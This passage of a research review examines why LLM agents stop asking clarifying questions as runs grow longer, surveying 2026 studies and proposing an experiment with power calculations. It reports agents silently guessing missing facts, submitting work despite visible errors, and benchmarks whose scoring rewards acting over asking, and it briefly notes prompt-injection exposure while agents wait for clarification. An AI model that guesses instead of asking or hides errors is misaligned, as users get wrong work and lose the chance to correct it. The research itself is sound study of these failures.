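(I converted the percentages from the slopes in the paper.) Mittal concludes that step count, not context length, drives the decline, because shortening the history made things worse. But shortening the history also removed the model's earlier working. The last row also counts against the conclusion, because success fell just as fast when everything was in one prompt and the model took no separate steps. The decline apparently depended on the number of operations that had to go right, which is a property of the task. The paper also projects 42% success on eight-step tasks from a reliability of 0.61 per step, but its own formula gives 0.61⁸,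 or about 2%.

In another variation of the stock-trading test, Arike and colleagues kept the steps but removed their meaning by replacing the agent's past messages, tool calls and tool results with random strings. They left the user's messages in place. The agents drifted more as the number of these exchanges grew, as one would expect if they copied the pattern of replies. But the agents had also lost every past tool result, and most of the supporting correlations weren't statistically significant. Arike and colleagues call the evidence "only suggestive".

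### Keeping the work and dropping the history

Progress is the hardest of the three to isolate because an agent normally gets a half-finished task by doing the first half itself, but another agent can do that half instead. In *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026), the model Qwen3.6-27B began 75 code repairs, and the researchers interrupted it at fixed moments, such as its first edit or first test result. They froze the project's files at each of 181 such points and gave them to a new agent. In one condition the new agent received only the files and the original request, and in another it also received the full record of the first agent's work.

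| New agent | Solved, files only | Solved, files and record | Median actions and results, files only | Median actions and results, files and record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.4% | 52.5% | 99 | 41 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 42.5% | 49.2% | 49 | 21 |
| Devstral Small 2 | 34.3% | 49.2% | 175 | 73 |

The files were identical in both conditions, so progress was the same and only the history differed. The study had no information gaps and nobody to ask, but it shows that this manipulation works. The difficulty is that a fresh agent without the record needed more than twice as many actions and results to work out what its predecessor had done as an agent with the record. If an information gap appeared only after that, the fresh agent would already have a long record of its own.

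*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) uses a related arrangement in which the earlier history and the handoff point stay fixed and the model that takes over changes. This would let researchers test whether one model asks for help less often than another in the same situation, which ordinary runs don't allow because each model produces its own history.

### An experiment that could separate them

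No published study seems to have combined these methods with a real information gap. The design below is my own, and I inferred its predictions from the three proposed causes.

Testing the gap requires an early clue that the agent won't see again, because otherwise the agent has no doubt that could fade. Suppose the agent writing the quarterly report reads in a description of the sales table that the Paris office's sales are in euros and that it must convert them at "the agreed rate". No file gives that rate. Later the agent receives the list of sales, without currency signs, and has to finish the report. An agent that has lost the clue will add euros to dollars. The researchers count how often the agent asks about the rate before it delivers the report.

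Everything up to the list of sales is written in advance, so each agent starts from the same record. Only the part between the clue and the list changes.

| Version | What comes between the clue and the list | Steps so far | Context, in tokens | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short run | Nothing | 2 | 5,000 | Not started |
| Long text | One unrelated document of 60,000 tokens | 3 | 65,000 | Not started |
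| Short steps | 40 status checks with replies such as "job 12 finished" | 42 | 8,000 | Not started |
| Finished work | Nothing, but the folder holds a nearly complete report | 2 | 5,000 | Nearly complete |
| Full run | 40 ordinary steps of work on the report | 42 | 65,000 | Nearly complete |

The nearly complete report uses a guessed exchange rate, which must be labelled as assumed. Otherwise, a fresh agent could reasonably think that someone had already asked about it. The rate should also sit in a single cell that updates every figure, so that correcting it takes one step. The answer is then almost as useful as it was at the start, and the amount of rework is not a good reason for an agent not to ask.

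Two more versions start from the full run. One presents the same record as another agent's work. The other adds an earlier question on a different matter, along with the user's answer. To remove a past question instead, researchers can have the user volunteer the answer, as in the self-imitation test described earlier.

The predictions of the commitment explanation depend on what keeps the agent from asking for help. An agent may favor the guessed rate because that rate is already in the report (anchoring) or because the agent did the work itself (past effort).

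| Comparison | Dilution | Commitment | Self-imitation | Causes with the same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long text against short run | Asks less | No change | No change | Commitment and self-imitation |
| Short steps against short run | Little change | No change | Asks less | Dilution and commitment |
| Finished work against short run | No change | Asks less if anchored; no change if past effort matters | No change | Dilution and self-imitation |
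| Full run against short run | Asks less | Asks less | Asks less | All three |
| Full run by another agent against full run | No change | No change if anchored; asks more if past effort matters | Asks more if it copies only its own turns; no change if it copies any record | Depends on the form of each cause |
| Full run with a past question against full run | No change | No change | Asks more | Dilution and commitment |

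Ordinary logs provide only the comparison between the full run and the short run, and all three causes would produce the same result there. Each of the first three comparisons isolates one cause, but commitment through past effort would show up only when the researchers attribute the record to another agent. The same is true of one form of self-imitation. The past question then helps to tell these two apart, because past effort gives an agent no reason to ask more after an unrelated question.

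Evidence is mixed on whether it matters who a model thinks did the earlier work. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, had Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, choose between two latitudes for a city. The model then saw advice, supposedly from another model, and chose again. It changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when the researchers had hidden it. The difference disappeared when they attributed the visible answer to another model. By contrast, the dead-end searches described earlier had much the same effect whether the agent or a previous assistant had supposedly run them. Attribution may matter differently for a short quiz answer than for a long search, so I wouldn't predict the result for a report.

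Several details could spoil the experiment:

- The unrelated document should be ordinary prose, such as a supplier contract, because random tokens may simply confuse the agent. A second version with text about sales would show whether content matters more than length.
- Every version needs a twin in which the table description gives the exchange rate. If agents with the rate also fail to finish the report after 60,000 tokens of padding, their silence about a missing rate proves little. The twin also shows how many questions they ask for other reasons.
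- Timestamps should be the same throughout, or absent.
- The description of the other agent's record must be neutral. KC and Budathoki told their new agents to verify what they inherited, which could prompt questions by itself.
- The instructions must not confine questions to a planning phase, since that rule alone would produce a decline.

The effects may also combine. An agent might keep a doubt through a long document, and also when it finds finished work, but lose it when both are present. If asking drops in the full run but in none of the simpler versions, the researchers would need to test combinations. Setting steps, context length and progress each to low or high gives eight versions. All eight are possible because a run can include any combination of a series of status checks, a long document and a finished report.

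### How many runs it would take

Suppose agents ask about the rate in 20% of short runs, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 10%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the approximate number of runs needed is

runs per version = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where 7.85 reflects that standard. For 20% and 10%, this gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.09) ÷ 0.01, or about 196 runs. Seven versions would therefore take around 1,400 runs for each model. With six comparisons, a false alarm somewhere becomes more likely. A stricter threshold to allow for that raises the requirement to about 300 runs per version, or 2,100 in all.

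Many existing experiments are much smaller. With 30 runs per version, as in each condition of Gamage's trials, researchers would expect six questions in one version and three in the other, and would have at best a one-in-five chance of detecting the drop. A null result would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether agents ask less.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, and repeated attempts at one task usually aren't. If the correlation between two runs of the same task is 0.2, then 20 runs on each of ten tasks give about as much information as 42 independent runs. Two runs on each of 100 tasks, also 200 in total, give as much as about 167. Using the same tasks in every version recovers some of the lost information, but writing many tasks is still better than repeating a few. The test would need dozens of gaps like the euro one, in other kinds of work.

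How often agents ask for help during the short run matters even more. The table shows how many runs it takes to detect a halving of that rate, for different starting rates.

| Asks in the short run | Asks after the change | Runs per version |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 55 |
| 20% | 10% | 196 |
| 4% | 2% | 1,138 |

The experiment would be slow and expensive with agents that ask in only a few percent of runs. Researchers should therefore first test gaps on short runs and keep those that prompt a question about half the time. The results would then cover gaps that agents notice fairly easily, and might not carry over to subtler ones.

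## Instructions, context edits and training that change how often agents ask

Researchers have tried many ways to make agents ask more, and whether each one works is a clue to why agents stay silent. For example, repeating an instruction should help if early text loses its influence, and making the agent consider at every step whether to ask should help if it has fallen into a habit of not asking. These clues are weak, because a forceful instruction may make an agent ask regardless of why it was silent.

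### What the harness allows

*HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the harness matters. It reused the tasks from HIL-BENCH, which also came from the data company Scale AI. Each task has several gaps that only a simulated person can fill. The original study used a research harness called SWE-agent. *HiL-Dynamics* instead used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, Codex with GPT-5.5, Google's Antigravity with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenCode with GLM-5.1. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

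With default settings, the agents rarely asked. Claude Code, Codex and Antigravity each have a tool for asking questions, but Trinh and colleagues found that the harness sometimes strongly discouraged or prevented questions during implementation, as opposed to planning. A late decline caused this way would come from the product rather than the model, as with Claude Code's Plan Mode. Under such a harness, the agent writing the quarterly report could ask about the quarter at step 2, while it was still planning, but not about the exchange rate at step 14. The ask hazard would drop sharply when planning ended, whereas dilution and self-imitation should lower it gradually.

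Trinh and colleagues then tried to get the agents to ask. They added a file of instructions on when and how to ask, put firmer guidance in the system prompt, and gave the agents a second asking tool that they hoped would avoid the restrictions on the built-in one. Their strongest wording was that the agent must ask, that it would fail the task if it didn't, and that answers implied by the code weren't good enough. As before, one success in three attempts counted as a pass.

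| | Codex with GPT-5.5 | Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed with default settings | 7% | 3% |
| Tasks passed with the strongest wording | 53% | 12% |
| Change in questions per attempt | from 0.5 to 4.7 | up by 0.9 |

The Codex result shows that GPT-5.5 could find many of the gaps, so its silence under the default settings didn't reflect a fixed limit on its ability. No agent can reliably pass a HIL-BENCH task without filling every gap, so in about half of the tasks it must have asked all the right questions at least once. Under the default settings, it may have noticed the gaps and guessed, or it may not have looked for them because the instructions didn't tell it to. If dilution had been severe in these runs, the instruction should also have lost its effect before the agent reached the later gaps.

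We can't attribute the improvement to the wording alone, because the default and tuned versions differed in several ways, including the extra tool. The tasks also favour any instruction to ask, since all of them lack some information. The same wording might lead agents to ask many pointless questions when a request is complete. Even the best versions did much worse than agents that had all the information from the start.

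Claude Code responded more to a different change. Its instructions had let it skip a question if it could find the answer in the code. When Trinh and colleagues removed that exception, its pass rate rose by 22%. This must be a relative increase, because its best pass rate in any version was 15%. It had apparently been inferring answers when it should have asked a person.

Inference of this kind could also make agents ask less late in a run. An agent that has read 40 files has more hints to base a guess on than one that has read two, so its guess can seem better supported even if none of the files contains the answer. In the quarterly report example, the agent might find an old spreadsheet with a euro rate and take that as the company's rule. This explanation doesn't require the agent's doubt to fade or the agent to become attached to a plan, and no one seems to have tested it.

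The harness also affected the order in which agents worked. In SWE-agent, GPT models asked early, while Claude models explored more before asking. In Codex, GPT-5.5 shifted towards exploring first. With the tuned instructions, it still explored first but asked more overall. Trinh and colleagues report the order in which agents explored, asked and wrote code, but not the chance of asking at each step, so the study can't show whether any of the agents became less likely to ask late in a run.

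The runs also ended differently. GPT-5.5 checked its work far less in SWE-agent, and in Codex it often submitted despite visible errors when it could still have asked for help.

### Reminders and edits to the record

Trinh and colleagues found that repeated, strongly worded reminders raised pass rates somewhat. That fits the dilution account, but the reminders also added emphasis by warning the agent that it would let the user down if it didn't ask. A cleaner test would state the instruction once for one group of agents and repeat it word for word every ten steps for another, then compare how often each group asks about a gap that appears late.

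Some models don't ask for help even when instructed to. Gemini 3 Flash never asked in Gulati and colleagues' office tasks, though the prompt told it to. Those tasks were fairly short, so the instruction probably wasn't lost in a long context.

Other remedies edit the agent's context. Replacing failed calls with short descriptions made a small model less likely to repeat those calls, and keeping the hedges in stored notes doubled the share of access requests that an agent escalated to a person. The second result is better evidence that editing the context can restore help-seeking, but it concerns single decisions. No published study seems to have edited the context of a long run and then counted the agent's questions.

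### Rating a question against every other action

An agent in an ordinary harness can ask for help at any step, but nothing makes it compare asking with making its next tool call. Gao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, made that comparison explicit with a method called ACTION-RATING. At each decision point, the agent rates every available action, including asking for help, on a single scale. If asking gets the highest rating, it asks.

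They tested the method on customs classification. The Harmonized Tariff Schedule, which the United States uses to set import duties, is a tree with about 30,000 entries. The agent starts at the top and chooses a branch at each level until it reaches a ten-digit code. One of the researchers points out in an essay, also called *Knowing When to Ask*, that an agent that takes a wrong branch at the second level can't recover at the sixth.

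The ratings distinguish two reasons for asking that a single confidence score would not. Suppose, as an invented example, that the agent has to classify a chair whose material isn't stated. If it rates "wood", "metal" and "plastic" all at 1 out of 5 and asking at 3, it has no acceptable branch, and Gao and colleagues call the question mandatory. If the description mentions an oak finish, the agent might rate "wood" at 4 and asking at 5. The question is then opportunistic, because the agent has an acceptable branch but rates asking higher.

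Gao and colleagues tested nine language models on three sets of products. As the agents' questions shifted from mandatory to opportunistic, the share followed by a correct next choice rose from 50% to 74%. This doesn't prove that opportunistic questions are more useful. The 74% partly reflects easier decisions, because an agent that already has a good favourite would often choose correctly without help.

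With reliable answers, accuracy on the full ten-digit code rose by up to 16.2 percentage points. Gao and colleagues treat this as an upper limit, since real people would answer less reliably than their controlled source. When they made the answers worse, accuracy fell by 18.8 points, but the agents kept asking in much the same places. They conclude that knowing where to ask is separate from the quality of the help. This stability is partly a weakness, because a sensible agent would rely less on a person whose answers kept being wrong.

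The experiment is only suggestive as a test of self-imitation. Agents should ask more under this method if they had previously failed to consider asking, but classifying a product takes only a handful of choices, so there is little record to imitate. The method also wouldn't stop an agent from rating its own plan too highly. For example, an agent committed to January–March for the quarterly report could consider asking about the quarter at step 18, rate asking below drawing the charts, and do the same at every later step.

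### Scores that pay nothing for a question

Agents may also be slow to ask because common tests don't reward it. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) examined the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test of how well models call tools. A scripted user sends each message on a fixed schedule, whatever the model does, and the scorer compares the result with one expected path. A model that stops to ask a question gets no answer and no credit for asking.

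Some of the benchmark's requests come in two versions, one complete and one missing a needed fact, which makes it possible to check whether a model acts only when it should. In 223 of these pairs, the fact governs a call that changes something, such as a booking. When the study added one line to the prompt that pushed seven models to act, their official scores rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points, but they got no better at telling complete requests from incomplete ones. A line with the opposite message made them better at this but lowered the score in three of the four task categories.

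Training models to do well on scores like this would make them ask rarely. It would lower their chance of asking at every step, so it would not by itself cause a late decline. But their weaker tendency to ask would be easier to suppress.

### Rewarding useful questions

Elfeki and colleagues used HIL-BENCH to test existing agents and to train one to ask for help. They trained Qwen3-32B with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens the behavior that earns the most reward. They trained it separately on 120 coding tasks and 120 database tasks, and held back 30 tasks of each kind for testing.

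The agent earned 0.3 for each question that matched a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the run, it also received a reward equal to the share of the task's gaps it had asked about. An agent that asked nothing earned zero. If a task had four gaps and the agent asked five questions, three of which matched different gaps, it earned 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 3/4 = 1.45.

This reward favors asking. In the same task, a question that matches one more gap adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, and one that misses subtracts 0.1. Another question therefore raises the expected reward whenever its chance of matching a new gap is above 0.1 ÷ 0.65, or about 15%. Most users would want a higher chance than that before an agent interrupted them.

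The trained model asked about more of the gaps, and more of its questions were relevant. It also passed more of the held-out tasks. Training on either database or coding tasks improved its questions on the other kind, though by less than training on that kind directly. Elfeki and colleagues show these gains in a chart without discussing their size. With 30 test tasks, one task changes the pass rate by more than 3 percentage points.

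Scale AI describes the transfer between kinds of task as the most important finding, and takes it as evidence that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve. But the model may just have become more willing to ask, which would help on both kinds because every held-out task contains gaps. The improvement in relevance is some evidence against this explanation, but testing on tasks without gaps would be a better check.

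Elfeki and colleagues did not measure when in a run the trained agent asked questions, and their reward doesn't depend on timing. A question about the quarter earns 0.3 whether the agent asks it at step 2 or step 30. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the finished work is right, so an agent could build the wrong report, ask all the right questions afterwards and earn the full reward. The higher pass rate shows that the trained agent used at least some of the answers it received, but a developer who wants to stop agents from going silent late in a run would need to reward them for asking before they do the work that depends on the answer.

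### Teaching an agent when to ask

Several training methods from 2026 do more to reward asking at the right moment. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents one called CIGAsk, which has separate rewards for whether to ask and what to ask. In one of its examples, which is close to the quarterly report, a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019.

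The reward for a good question depends on a second model, which is frozen during training. This model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply in the conversation, and the reward is larger the more the reply raises that probability. A separate reward covers the decision to ask. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, loses 0.3 for asking about a clear one or staying silent on an ambiguous one, and gets 0 for staying silent on a clear one.

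The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about financial tables. The answer score, from 0 to 1, measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one.

| Version of the model | Asked when the request was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to answer at once | 0% | 0% | 0.31 |
| Told always to ask first | 100% | 100% | 0.18 |
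| Told to choose at each turn | 33% | 41% | 0.48 |
| Trained on example conversations | 0% | 0% | 0.58 |
| CIGAsk | 87% | 26% | 0.80 |

Prompts changed how often the model asked but didn't make it more selective. When it could choose, it asked more often about clear requests than about ambiguous ones. After training on example conversations that contained clarifying questions, the model gave better answers but never asked a question itself. Only training with rewards made it ask mostly when it should. But these conversations allow at most three questions, with no work between them, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent would ask at step 14 of a long run.

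*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) shows that training can itself make an agent stop asking too soon. Models had to work out which object a user meant, and some conversations needed two or three questions. In one training run with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, the model stopped asking a second question after about 8,000 practice conversations. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of the conversations that needed more.

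The model still earned an average reward of 0.881, compared with 0.940 for the best method, BACE, so a developer who watched only the reward could easily have missed the change. BACE answered on time and correctly in 85% of the conversations that needed two questions and 56% of those that needed three, while GRPO averaged 66% and 25%. The ask hazard wouldn't reveal this failure either, because it covers only the first question in a run.

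*Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) trains a model on the choice it faces at a single step. The method returns to that step in a recorded run, samples eight alternative questions and continues the run to the end with each one. All eight versions share the same history, so any systematic difference in outcome comes from the question. When the agent still lacks information the task needs, the training also ranks asking above stopping. The method could in principle make the same comparison at step 14 of the quarterly report, but in this study a search tool answers the questions, so the agent never interrupts anyone.

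### Giving the questions to a separate model

A developer can also have a separate model decide when to ask, instead of the agent. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, added a small model called a clarifier to agents that handle simulated customer requests for a shop and an airline. After each tool call, the clarifier reads the record and either asks the user a question or stays silent. It gets the same growing context as the agent, but it didn't write the earlier actions and has no plan of its own to stick to.

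The clarifier was trained to ask questions that reveal what the user wants. Its reward is how much the user's reply raises the average log probability per token that it assigns to the user's true goal. It earns zero if it asks nothing. The average reward reached about 0.15 during training, which makes each token of the goal about 16% more probable. For a goal of 20 tokens, the whole text becomes about 20 times as probable.

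Before training, the clarifier asked 4.2 questions per task, and the agent succeeded slightly less often than with no clarifier (14.9% against 15.4%). After training, the clarifier asked 1.3 questions per task, and the agent succeeded in 17.8% of tasks. When the agent had the user's full request from the start, it succeeded in 18%, so the trained clarifier recovered nearly all that this agent could gain from the missing facts. Across five agent models, average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%. Most of that gain came from 50 airline tasks, where one task changes the success rate by 2 percentage points.

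The untrained clarifier asked questions readily, which suggests that a model whose only job is to look for gaps is less likely to stop asking than one that is also doing the work. It is unknown whether the clarifier would keep asking late in a long run. Deng and colleagues took their training examples only from the first 16 agent steps of each run, and they report how many questions the clarifier asked but not when.

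*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has a similar limitation. It counts a run as having asked if the agent asked at any step, so an agent that learned to ask just before submitting would score as well as one that asked in time.

### What more questions cost

An agent that asks more will also ask more unnecessary questions. CIGAsk's rate of asking on clear requests is 26%, which adds up because most requests are clear. If 16% of requests are ambiguous, as in the financial dataset, then out of 100 requests the model would ask questions on roughly 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones, so roughly three in five of its interruptions would be unnecessary.

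Extra questions can also harm the work. Deng and colleagues made the clarifier ask questions and varied the maximum number. Raising the limit from zero to a moderate level increased the success rate from about 15% to over 21%, but beyond 16 questions the runs became longer and success didn't improve. They suggest that redundant exchanges distract the agent. The best results came with far more questions than the 1.3 that the trained clarifier asked, so a developer has to weigh a few percentage points of success against more interruptions.

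In *Value of Information*, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose a rule for when an agent should ask for help. It weighs the risk of the task, the ambiguity of the request and the user's effort, and developers don't have to tune a threshold. An agent that followed it should be more likely to ask before emailing figures to the board than before choosing a chart's colours.

Asking for clarification also carries a security risk. *ASPI*, a test of ten models, found that agents waiting for clarification are more exposed to instructions an attacker has planted in the text they read.

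Interruptions are harder to manage when one person supervises several agents. Wang and colleagues show that whether an agent should ask then depends on more than its own uncertainty, because each question takes up attention that another agent may need. Which question the person should answer first depends on all the questions waiting, so no method that ranks the agents one by one can always be best. The agent writing the quarterly report might therefore be right to delay its step 14 question about the exchange rate while the user deals with something more urgent, if it has other work to do and asks before it delivers the report.
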